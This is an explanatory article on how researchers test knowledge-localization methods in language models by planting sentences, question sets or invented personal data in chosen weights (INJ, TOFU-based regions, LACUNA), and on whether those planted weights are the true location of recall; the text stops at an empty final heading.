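# Testing Knowledge Localization Methods on Facts Planted at Known Places in a Model

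## What it means to locate knowledge in a model, and why a known answer is needed

Knowledge localization is the attempt to identify which parts of a language model are responsible for its recall of a particular text or fact. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. During training, the model acquires facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and whole passages that it can repeat word for word. The finished model has no record of which weights hold which item. Researchers have proposed many localization methods to find them, and some have tested these methods by planting an item in weights they chose and checking whether a method identifies those weights.

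### Feed-forward blocks and value vectors

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the token's running state, from layer to layer. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Much localization research focuses on the feed-forward blocks because earlier work found signs that they act as the model's memory.

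A feed-forward block consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function σ in between. In the notation that Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) use in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, leaving out the layer index:

h = σ(Wx)

o = Vh

Here x is the running state as it enters the block, h is a longer list called the hidden layer, and o is the output, which the model adds to the running state. Each entry of h is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. The hidden layer is typically four times as long as the running state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). That paper also includes constant bias terms, which are omitted here. The 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 numbers in its running state and 3,072 neurons in each layer.

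Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one number from the list. The second equation is therefore the same as

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of V. These columns are the value vectors. The activation of neuron i sets how much of value vector i goes into the output, and if the activation is zero, that vector contributes nothing. Ablation relies on this: researchers set hᵢ to zero at test time, which removes vᵢ from the sum and leaves the block's other terms alone.

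*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the sum as a memory lookup. Each row of W is a key that responds to some pattern in the input, the activation is a "memory coefficient", and the value vector is what the lookup returns. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) then worked out how a single term changes the prediction. If eᵥᵥ is the vector for word w, adding hᵢvᵢ to the running state multiplies that word's unnormalized probability by exp(eᵥᵥ · hᵢvᵢ). So each value vector carries a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the activation sets how strongly that ranking affects the prediction. One value vector in GPT-2 ranks "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top.

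The memory picture has some support, though less than the coffee example might suggest. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect 120 of GPT-2's roughly 36,000 value vectors. The students matched about 37% of the top-ranked tokens to a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think the 37% is an underestimate because the task was hard.

### Memorized sequences and facts

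A memorized sequence is a training text that the model continues word for word, or nearly so, when given its opening. A researcher can easily check for one by giving the model the first part of the text and comparing its output with the rest. Some definitions are stricter than others; *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists one that counts a string only if it occurs in no more than k training examples.

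A fact has no fixed wording, so researchers usually write it as a triplet, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), an example from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). If a model has this knowledge, it should complete both "The capital of Ireland is" and a paraphrase of it with "Dublin".

A model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, and asked about the rest. With a single biography per person, the models learned the text but could barely answer the questions, even with longer training or larger models.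 Accuracy rose sharply when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person or shuffled their sentences. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that training on structured lists of facts about invented events improved question answering least, while training on varied documents improved it more.

Recall of facts learned in ordinary training also depends partly on wording. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. The open model Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Spelling variants lowered accuracy only a little, while aliases and abbreviations lowered it more. An entity's total frequency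 under all its names also helped to predict accuracy, which suggests that some of what the model has learned is shared across names.

Neurons that a localization method finds with one prompt may reflect the prompt's wording and have little to do with the fact. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) raises a different difficulty with long texts, arguing that verbatim memory of a full paragraph, unlike knowledge of a single fact, cannot be a single encoding at one point in the model.

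### What a localization method returns, and why people want one

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines localization generally as identifying the components of a model responsible for a certain behaviour. A localization method takes a model and a target text or fact, scores each neuron or weight by its importance for that target, and returns those with the highest scores. Chang and colleagues choose k in advance and take the top k% of neurons in every layer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead takes every component whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

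The choice of cut-off can affect how localized knowledge appears. A fixed percentage always returns some neurons, whether or not the knowledge is stored in a small part of the model, and it returns the same number from every layer. Dai and colleagues instead used a threshold, then kept only the neurons that recurred across most of a set of varied prompts for the same fact, hoping to discard those that respond to syntax or particular words. They found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, but they had adjusted the recurrence requirement until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of that adjustment.

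Researchers want to locate knowledge in a model partly so that they can correct it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the aim of knowledge editing as changing one association, such as where Rome is, so that the change holds across rephrasings and leaves the model's other knowledge and general quality intact. Another reason is privacy. Models memorize e-mail addresses and phone numbers from their training data, and Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note in *LACUNA* that filtering the data and retraining is too expensive to be practical. Unlearning methods therefore try to erase the information from the trained model, and some of them do this by finding the responsible weights and changing them. If they change the wrong weights, the model may stop giving out a phone number that is still stored in its weights.

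### Three claims under one word

"The fact is localized" can mean that someone can read it out of a few units, that intervening on a few units changes the model's recall, or that updating a few weights changes the fact. People often switch between these claims, but each claim needs different evidence.

Researchers usually test the claim about reading out with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, in models trained on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could recover a person's attributes from the activations at the person's name. In models trained without that variety, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that point, but the model may not use it there and may also carry it elsewhere.

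Intervention gets closer to use. When Dai and colleagues set their knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen simply for being highly active changed it by little more than 1% either way. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked in the opposite direction, with a procedure called causal tracing:

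1. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored its internal states.
2. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one stored state, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that position. This is good evidence about which computations matter during recall, but it concerns activations, so any conclusion about particular weights is an inference.

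Editing methods test the claim about updating weights. Meng and colleagues built one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters the matrix V in one middle layer so that the hidden activations for a chosen subject produce a new output. In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But they also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle layers. If they are right, a successful edit shows that the layer can hold the fact, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit.

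Such edits also may not change a fact at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar and got equally clear results, with one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that" and another by "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model ranked higher. ROME's edits did not reliably carry over to synonyms or to the reversed statement. For example, a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also give Canada's capital as Rome, and vice versa. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights store patterns of token expression, which they do not consider knowledge.

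### Why the claims are hard to check

No one knows where a normally trained model keeps a given fact, so a surprising result has at least two explanations. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons that a method picks for different phrasings of one fact. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing, divided by the number found for at least one. In the model LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts scored below their threshold with all three methods they tried. When they erased the neurons found for one phrasing of such a fact, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the paraphrase score to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

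Chen and colleagues infer that the neurons depend on the query and that these facts have no fixed location. They may well be right, but the phrasings could also share neurons that all three methods miss. The erasure results make it harder to be optimistic about the methods, but they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct, because the experimenters erased only the neurons the methods had found.

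Editing does not establish where knowledge is located, either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, testing whether truthfulness could be localized to particular attention heads, the subunits of attention blocks. Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of the model Alpaca-7B and selected the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. With a standard edit, those heads beat random sets of 16 by a wide margin, as expected if the probes had located truthfulness. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each place, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

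A general trait like truthfulness may be easier to induce from many places than one fact about Canada, so the experiment does not apply directly to facts in feed-forward weights. But work closer to that case has reached similar conclusions. Hase and colleagues found that the success of factual edits was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that confining updates to located parameters indicates effective removal. Chang and colleagues consider ablation a stricter test than editing, because setting neurons to zero leaves much less freedom to produce the desired behaviour from the wrong place. But ablation measures the effect of losing some neurons without identifying the correct ones.

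Boglioni and colleagues object that making such a list by treating a trusted localization method's output as the truth is circular. If a second method picks 90% of the same neurons, this shows only that the two methods agree. Both may be wrong, perhaps for the same reason, and a better method would score lower for disagreeing with them. The 77% that Chen and colleagues report has the same weakness, since three methods that agree may all share an error.

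Experimenters can create a known answer by choosing where the knowledge will be stored before training the model on the data. Chang and colleagues choose a small random set of value vectors and let only those change while the model learns a new sentence. Boglioni and colleagues confine the personal details of invented people to chosen individual weights. Both groups then have a list of ground-truth weights that was made without any localization method, and they can score a method's results against it.

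## How knowledge is planted in chosen weights

Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step, a program computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts some text, and the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if any one weight rose slightly. An optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To plant knowledge in chosen weights, experimenters train the model on the new text but update only those weights.

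Let θ stand for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the size of the step. The mask m has a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other. In the simplest kind of training the ordinary step and the masked step are

θ ← θ − η g

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a 0 in the mask keeps its value. (Many optimizers also shrink all weights slightly at every step, so an experimenter who wants the others to stay fixed has to switch that off for them too.) The mask does not touch the forward pass, the computation that produces the model's predictions. All the weights help to produce the new text, but only the chosen ones learn from it, and these become the ground-truth weights.

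### INJ: one sentence in each copy of a model

The sentence to plant has to be new to the model, or other weights might already hold it. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences from ECBD-2021, a dataset of definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus behind COVID-19. They used four models whose training text came out before that year: two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Pythia, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. For each sentence they did the following:

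1. Make a fresh copy of the pretrained model.
2. Pool the value vectors of all layers and draw r% of them at random, where r is 1 in one set of runs and 0.1 in another.
3. Freeze everything else, including the attention blocks and the matrices W.
4. Train the copy on the sentence until the loss falls below 0.05.
5. Keep the trained copy together with the list of chosen vectors.

The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 value vectors of 768 numbers each. At 1%, the sentence goes into about 369 vectors, or 283,000 weights, and at 0.1% into about 37 vectors, or 28,000 weights. Those 37 vectors average about three per layer, but some layers get more than others because the vectors are drawn from the whole model at once.

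The loss is the usual one for language models. For a sentence of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

(1 / (T − 1)) · Σ −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed from t = 2 to T

The sum starts at the second token because these models have nothing from which to predict the first. A loss of 0.05 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 95%, as a geometric mean over the sentence. This is high enough that Chang and colleagues treat the first token alone as the opening and the rest of the sentence as the memorized continuation.

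INJ trains the model on only one wording of the definition, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on a single biography per person, so it plants a memorized sequence. The procedure does not require the trained copy to reproduce the definition of the Gamma variant in any other words.

Freezing W also limits what the planting can do. Training in INJ can change what a neuron adds to the running state, but not which inputs activate it. The gradient for a value vector is

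∂L/∂vᵢ = hᵢ · ∂L/∂o

so a neuron that is almost silent on the sentence passes almost no gradient to its value vector. Chang and colleagues count every chosen vector as part of the answer all the same, while granting that some may contribute nothing. They tried the 0.1% setting partly for this reason, since a model with less room has to use more of what it is given.

Using a separate copy for every sentence keeps the sentences from interfering with one another. This takes 156 copies for each model and each value of r, or 1,248 in total, but each copy needs only a short run on a single sentence. Because no copy holds two planted sentences with known locations, INJ can't test whether a method would tell one planted sentence from another.

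On the smallest GPT-2, the scores barely changed with a second random draw of vectors for every sentence or with an expanded set of 328 sentences covering 2021 to 2023. Chang and colleagues have released the prepared sentences and a script that plants them in any of the four models.

### A set of questions in one region

Lee and colleagues were studying removal, so they needed one model with some knowledge to erase and some to keep, and they needed to know where the first part was. Their material is TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about authors who do not exist. A tenth of it, 400 questions, is the forget set, and the remaining 3,600 are the retain set. They worked with two models of 7 to 8 billion weights that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct:

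1. Train the model on the retain set, with all weights free to change.
2. Draw 10% of the value vectors at random from the whole model. This is the target region.
3. Train the model from step 1 on the forget set, changing only the target region.
4. Draw another 10% of the value vectors from outside the target region, for comparison.

The design is useful because the model learns the retained authors in step 1, before step 3 adds the forget set. The model after step 1 has not been trained on the forget set, so it is exactly what a perfect removal should restore. Because step 3 changes only the target region, the experimenters know where the forget set was added and what the weights were beforehand.

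The target region is much larger than in INJ. LLaMA3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so 10% of its value vectors is almost 46,000 vectors, or about 188 million weights. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because a region of that size could learn the forget set about as well as the full model, and they still considered it small enough to count as local. They hoped that matching the full model would make the results more likely to hold for ordinary training, where every weight can change.

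The learning rate, which sets the step size, was 20 times higher for the forget set than for the retain set in LLaMA, and 30 times higher in OLMo2. A plausible reason is that when only a small group of weights is trained, each has to change more than it would if the whole model were trained. The settings for this step also include a weight of 2 on the retain set, which suggests that the retained questions stayed in the loss to keep the model from forgetting them. If so, the target vectors also learned a little about the authors the model was supposed to keep, and the region does not hold only the forget set.

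Training stopped after five passes through the data, with no target for the loss. TOFU's content is also closer to knowledge than a single definition is, because the model has to answer questions, although the questions and answers have fixed wordings too. Lee and colleagues repeated the planting five times for each model with different random regions. They ran three more random draws with a set of 2,025 computer-generated personal records, which contain details such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

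### Masks that depend on the text

Both procedures use one mask for the whole planting step, during which the model learns nothing else. In ordinary training, a phone number might appear between a news story and a piece of code, and the model learns from all of them together. Planting facts then requires a mask that changes with the text.

This idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who wanted to decide in advance which part of a network learns from which data. Programs compute gradients by backpropagation: they start at the loss and work backwards through the network, passing a signal from each operation to the ones that fed it. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a number α chosen for each training example and each connection. For an operation v whose output goes to the operations u, the altered gradient (marked with a tilde) is

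∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v, summed over all such u

With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the signal along that connection, so nothing behind it learns through that route. The forward pass stays the same. In code it takes one line, which replaces a layer's output a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the model's predictions do not change.

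In an experiment similar to planting, Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million weights from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass only through the first number of the running state in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that number. Other forms of the same word came next, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and, a little further down, Sacramento, none of which they had routed there. This grouping of related content is useful for removing a whole topic, but it also means that a mask on the gradient controls where the model learns the labelled text without controlling what else it learns there.

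Cloud and colleagues put their masks on activations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved them to the weights: the program computes the gradient for every weight in the normal way, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the chosen region before the optimizer acts. The two versions sound nearly the same, but they differ in just the weights that matter here. In a feed-forward block the gradients for a neuron's value vector and for its activation are

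∂L/∂vᵢ = hᵢ · ∂L/∂o

∂L/∂hᵢ = vᵢ · ∂L/∂o

A mask on the activation sets the second gradient to zero, so row i of W learns nothing, and neither do earlier layers through this neuron. But the first gradient comes directly from the block's output and doesn't pass through the second, so the value vector still learns from text that should not change it. Masking the activation also changes the gradient that reaches all the earlier weights, including those that are supposed to learn. A mask on the weights has neither problem, and Shilov and colleagues found that it did less damage to the model's other abilities.

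Both groups wanted to delete the region after training, so Shilov and colleagues added a second step. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in every layer for Spanish. On part of the English text, they also switched off the reserved weights in the forward pass, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Setting those weights to zero after training then removed mainly the model's knowledge of Spanish.

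The tests of localization have no such step. They start from finished or nearly finished models and plant text in weights the model already uses for other things. Setting those weights to zero would remove the planted text along with whatever else they contributed. Only restoring the old values undoes the planting exactly.

### LACUNA: personal data mixed into continued training

LACUNA, by Boglioni and colleagues, plants personal details of 1,200 invented people while the model goes on learning from ordinary text. The details include e-mail addresses, phone numbers, driver's license numbers and birth cities. The models are OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, from a family whose developers publish intermediate versions saved during training. The smaller one had already read about 4 trillion tokens at the point where the planting starts. The procedure is:

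1. Divide the people into six groups.
2. For each group, draw a random 5% of the model's individual weights, with no weight going to more than one group.
3. Mix the texts about the people with ordinary text.
4. Take one example from the mixture and compute its gradient for all weights. If the example is about a person, set the gradient to zero outside that person's group mask. If it is ordinary text, leave the gradient whole.
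5. Add the result to a running total, and go on to the next example.
6. When the batch is complete, let the optimizer take one step with the total, and start again.

For a batch of B examples, the gradient that reaches the optimizer is

G = (1/B) · Σ m_b ⊙ g_b, summed over the examples b

where g_b is the gradient of one example and m_b is its mask, all ones for ordinary text. Training programs usually process many examples at once and return a single gradient in which the examples are already mixed, and by then it is too late to give each its own mask. This is why LACUNA handles them one by one, at some cost in speed.

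Suppose a batch has one text about a person in group 1, one about a person in group 4, and two pages of ordinary text. Weights in group 1's mask are trained on the first text and the two pages, and weights in group 4's mask are trained on the second text and the two pages. Weights in neither mask are trained only on the two pages. All of these weights are updated in the same optimizer step. Most optimizers also carry over part of their earlier steps, but this does not spread a group's personal data to weights outside its mask, because the earlier steps for those weights did not use that data either. Weights outside the masks can still adjust to what the weights inside have learned, because they are trained on ordinary text at the same time.

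Together the six masks cover 30% of the weights, and the other 70% never receive a gradient from the personal data. Unlike INJ, LACUNA has several groups of planted items with different known locations in one model. Experimenters can therefore tell a removal method to erase details from one group and keep those of another, then check which weights it changed.

Masks over single weights take up a lot of memory. Each yes-or-no entry needs only one bit, but programs normally store it in a whole byte. For a model of 7 billion weights, six masks would take up 42 gigabytes, about three times as much as the model itself at the usual 16 bits per weight. LACUNA packs eight entries into each byte, which reduces the masks to a little over 5 gigabytes. For each example, the program unpacks the entries it needs and multiplies the gradient by them.

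Boglioni and colleagues also considered masks made of whole neurons and attention heads. They chose single weights because such masks assume nothing about the model's architecture, and in early trials the models memorized about equally well with either kind. As a result, the planted weights are scattered throughout the model. A value vector in OLMo2 1B has 2,048 numbers, of which about 100 belong to any one group. No whole neuron belongs to a group, so a method that returns whole neurons, as those in INJ do, could not reproduce the mask even if it worked perfectly.

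The figure of 5% also came from trials. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized the details well enough to be useful. Chang and colleagues could use far smaller fractions of the weights because each copy of their models had only one sentence to learn, whereas a LACUNA group averages about 200 people and must share its weights with the ordinary text.

### Getting the details out again

A model trained on a text containing someone's phone number may still fail to give the number when asked. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tune their models to answer questions after the planting. They tune only the last two layers, out of 16 in the smaller model and 32 in the larger, so the planted weights in all the lower layers stay unchanged. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights as they are.

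Each question follows a template that gives the person's name, then up to four known details, and ends by asking for another. For example, a question might give a person's name and birth city and ask for their e-mail address. The templates cover 27 kinds of detail and word each question in several ways, so answering correctly requires more than continuing one fixed sentence.

The next check is how many details such prompts can extract. It is necessary because the mask shows only where the model was allowed to learn, and a detail the model never learned, such as a person's phone number, can't be found there. The masks clearly made memorizing harder, since more details could be extracted from models trained on the same material without masks. Of the four main kinds of detail, the models memorized driver's license numbers and e-mail addresses best and birth cities worst, but even for birth cities,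 enough could be extracted for the later tests of removal.

Learning the phone numbers could damage a model's general ability, which would make it a poor stand-in for a normal model. LACUNA checks for this with ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, three standard sets of multiple-choice questions on school science, everyday situations and academic subjects, respectively. The scores also serve as a baseline for measuring the damage done by removal methods.

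The percentages in the three designs refer to different things. Ten percent of the value vectors in LLaMA3.1-8B is about 2% of its weights, because value vectors make up less than a quarter of the model. As a share of a model's weights, a single LACUNA group is more than twice as large as the region Lee and colleagues use, and over 20 times as large as INJ's larger setting in the smallest GPT-2.

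| Test | Unit planted | Content | Share of the model used | Ordinary training alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INJ | Neuron (its value vector) | One sentence defining something new in 2021, per model copy | 1% or 0.1% of value vectors; about 0.2% or 0.02% of all weights in the smallest GPT-2 | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Neuron (its value vector) | 400 questions and answers about invented authors | 10% of value vectors; about 2% of all weights in LLaMA3.1-8B | No; training on the retain set comes first |
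| LACUNA | Single weight | Personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups | 5% of all weights per group, 30% in total | Yes; ordinary text updates every weight |

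## Whether the planted weights are the real and only location

Chang and colleagues score localization methods on the assumption that the weights they trained, and no others, are responsible for recalling the planted sentence. Their procedure guarantees only that training on that sentence changed no other weights. Some of the trained weights may contribute nothing to recall, which may also depend on weights they didn't train.

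### Chosen weights that may do nothing

Suppose half of the chosen value vectors don't contribute to recalling the sentence. A method that found every vector that does contribute would score about 50%. A method that found only half of the chosen vectors would get the same score in a model where all of them contribute, so we can't distinguish these cases from the score alone.

Chang and colleagues concede this point, which is partly why they also planted sentences in 0.1% of the vectors. If idle vectors were lowering the scores at 1%, recall should rise at 0.1%. Recall rose for every method on every model they tested at 0.1%, even though random guessing became ten times less successful. In the smallest GPT-2, it rose from 49.5% to 56.4% for Hard Concrete, which learns which neurons it can switch off without losing the sentence, and from 20.5% to 53.5% for integrated gradients, which adds up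 a neuron's gradients as its activation grows from zero.

Recall rose from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting even though the highest possible score fell, so the result is a little stronger than it looks. A method selects the same number of neurons in every layer, but some layers hold more planted neurons than others. In the smallest GPT-2, it selects three per layer at the 0.1% setting, so if a layer holds five planted neurons, it must miss two. Even a perfect method would average only about 78% recall at this setting, compared with about 92% at the 1% setting.

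But Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the rise. With 37 vectors instead of 369, the information may be more concentrated in each chosen vector and therefore easier to find. A method could then score better even if the same share of vectors were idle. A more direct check would be to return each chosen vector to its old value, one at a time, and measure how much worse the model does on the sentence. This would identify most idle vectors, although it could wrongly count two vectors as idle if each can make up for the loss of the other.

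LACUNA has less room to shrink the target, since masks of 1% and 2% were too small for its personal data. Boglioni and colleagues describe the lower limit as fairly sharp, but they leave the range between 2% and 5% to later work.

Most of the weights in a 5% mask could be idle even if a 2% mask fails. Suppose that only 40% of the weights in each mask are in a position to help. The useful weights then amount to 2% of the model in the larger mask and only 0.8% in the smaller one, which may be too few. Idle weights are probably a bigger problem in the design of Lee and colleagues, who chose a region large enough to learn about as well as the full model. Training has less need to use every vector in such a region.

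### Frozen weights that recall still needs

A planted value vector has no effect unless its neuron is active. Recalling the definition of the Gamma variant also requires attention blocks that carry "Gamma" forward to later words, rows of W that turn the result into activations, and later layers that turn the hidden state into the right next word. INJ freezes W and the attention blocks, but recall still depends on them.

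The set of weights needed to recall the sentence is therefore much larger than the set changed to plant it. INJ lists only the changed weights. If someone restores the old values of the chosen vectors, the copy becomes the original model again and can no longer recite the sentence.

Chang and colleagues deliberately leave some necessary parts out of the search. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back are needed for any text, so finding them would reveal nothing about a particular sentence. The case is less clear for a frozen neuron that responds to virus names, which might matter for this definition and for a few hundred other texts. A method gets no credit for picking that neuron, and the pick may take the place of a planted one because the method can name only a fixed number of neurons per layer.

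*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a strict standard for which components of a model's weights matter on a given input. The important components should reproduce the model's output no matter which of the others are kept with them. Planted value vectors can't meet this standard alone. The standard also counts components whose effects cancel. Suppose a frozen neuron raises the probability of a wrong word and a planted vector has been trained to lower it by the same amount. Removing both together changes nothing, so a test that does this would find neither important. Both are important under the strict standard, but INJ would list only the planted one.

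The planted text may also contain information the model had already learned. The definition of the Gamma variant mentions SARS-CoV-2 and the disease it causes. GPT-2's training data predates both, but the Pythia models' training data may well have covered them, in which case part of the sentence was already stored elsewhere before planting. LACUNA has a similar problem with e-mail addresses, which Boglioni and colleagues chose as an example of relatively predictable data. A model can often predict part of an address from the person's name. A driver's license number is harder to predict, so it is better suited to planting.

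Masking alone does not move knowledge that a model already has. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biology knowledge into designated experts, which are separate feed-forward blocks that can be deleted later. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the designated experts were deleted. Moving more of the knowledge took additional training that made the original experts forget it. Moving existing knowledge is harder than planting something new, but the result shows why it matters that the planted text is new to the model.

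In LACUNA, recall also depends on the last two layers, which none of the masks cover. Boglioni and colleagues tuned these layers to answer questions, using 150 of the 1,200 invented people and keeping the other 1,050 for the tests. The layers were therefore not trained directly on the test subjects' details, but the model needs these layers to give those details in an answer.

### Weights that adapt to the planted part

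Other weights that learn during or after the planting can come to depend on what the planted weights do. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found signs of this in a model with 344 million weights. They trained it from scratch on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times and showing another 20,000 once each. In every feed-forward block, the repeated stories updated only a reserved set of neurons, and the other stories updated only the rest.

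They then measured the loss on stories the model had never seen, with and without the reserved neurons. Switching off the reserved neurons raised the loss, and the increase grew as training continued, so the two groups had not become independent. With all its neurons active, the masked model also did worse than a normally trained one.

Part of the damage may have a simpler cause. The repeated stories are ordinary English, so the reserved neurons may have learned some general skills from them, and switching them off would remove those skills. To show that adaptation could cause damage without this, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a much simpler network, with two layers and no nonlinear function, in which only the second layer learns. Their argument goes as follows:

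1. Train two copies on the same ordinary examples in the same order. One copy also sees an extra example, once, and stores it in its reserved weights. At that moment the other weights are identical in both copies, so deleting the reserved weights would undo the memory exactly.
2. Continue with ordinary examples. The reserved weights no longer change, but they still take part in the forward pass. They therefore alter the prediction for any example that resembles the memorized one.
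3. This alteration is an error, and training corrects it by changing the other weights.
4. Delete the reserved weights. The alteration disappears but the correction remains, so the model now makes an error in the opposite direction.

Suppose the reserved weights raise an output by 1 on every ordinary example, and each training step removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 10 steps, the other weights lower the output by about 0.65 to compensate, and after 50 steps by nearly 1. Deleting the reserved weights then leaves the output too low by that amount.

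The theorem gives a minimum for the difference between the two copies after the deletion. For an input x, it is

N γ (1 − γ)^N c² ‖x‖

where N is the number of steps since the reserved weights last changed, γ is the learning rate, ‖x‖ is the length of the input and c is the smallest overlap between any two training inputs. The result depends on all the inputs overlapping, and if c were zero the minimum would be zero too. The formula also stops growing after about 1/γ steps. It proves that the other weights adapt, but it is weaker support for the idea that the damage keeps growing, which rests mainly on the experiment.

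Cloud and colleagues found similar damage in a small model trained on children's stories. After deleting the neurons they had reserved for stories about forests and trees, they trained the model briefly on other stories to repair it. Shilov and colleagues try to prevent the dependence from forming by switching off the reserved weights during some of the ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues developed a related method that switches on a fixed subset of the reserved neurons for each story. After they deleted all the reserved neurons, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. But its loss on the repeated stories rose to only about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memory.

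Adaptation is not a concern in INJ or in the design of Lee and colleagues, because planting changes only the chosen vectors and training then stops. It is more of a concern in LACUNA, where all the weights learn from ordinary text throughout training. The training mixture contains 4.3 billion tokens of this text and 3.4 billion about the invented people. Because the ordinary text also updates the planted weights, some of the correction can take place inside the mask, and the effect may be milder than in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues.

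### Traces that could give the answer away

Planting could also make the test too easy. If the planted weights ended up unusually large, for instance, a method could find them without detecting anything about the knowledge they hold. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier on the model's components to look for shifts caused by masked training. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.485, against 0.438 for random guessing. They consider the difference negligible.

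This makes it unlikely that the planting left an obvious trace in the weights. A better classifier might still find a subtler one, and someone with a copy of the model saved just before the planting could measure how far each weight had moved, which is a different and probably easier task. Cheating is harder in LACUNA because the planted weights are scattered singly, so a weak clue about one is little help in finding its neighbours. And someone who found all the planted weights would still have to work out which of the six groups each one belonged to.

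In INJ, comparing a trained copy with the original model would reveal the planted weights, because only the chosen vectors differ. The methods that Chang and colleagues test use only the trained copy, but one of them may still benefit from a trace left by planting. It scores each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by the length of its value vector. In Pythia-6.9B, this method found 7.9% of the planted neurons at the 1% setting and 34.0% at the 0.1% setting. Because Chang and colleagues chose the vectors at random and froze W, the method could beat chance only if planting had lengthened those vectors or made their neurons more active. Lengthening seems more likely, especially when a whole sentence has to fit into so few vectors. A fact learned gradually in ordinary training need not produce such long vectors.

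### Which claims the planted weights can support

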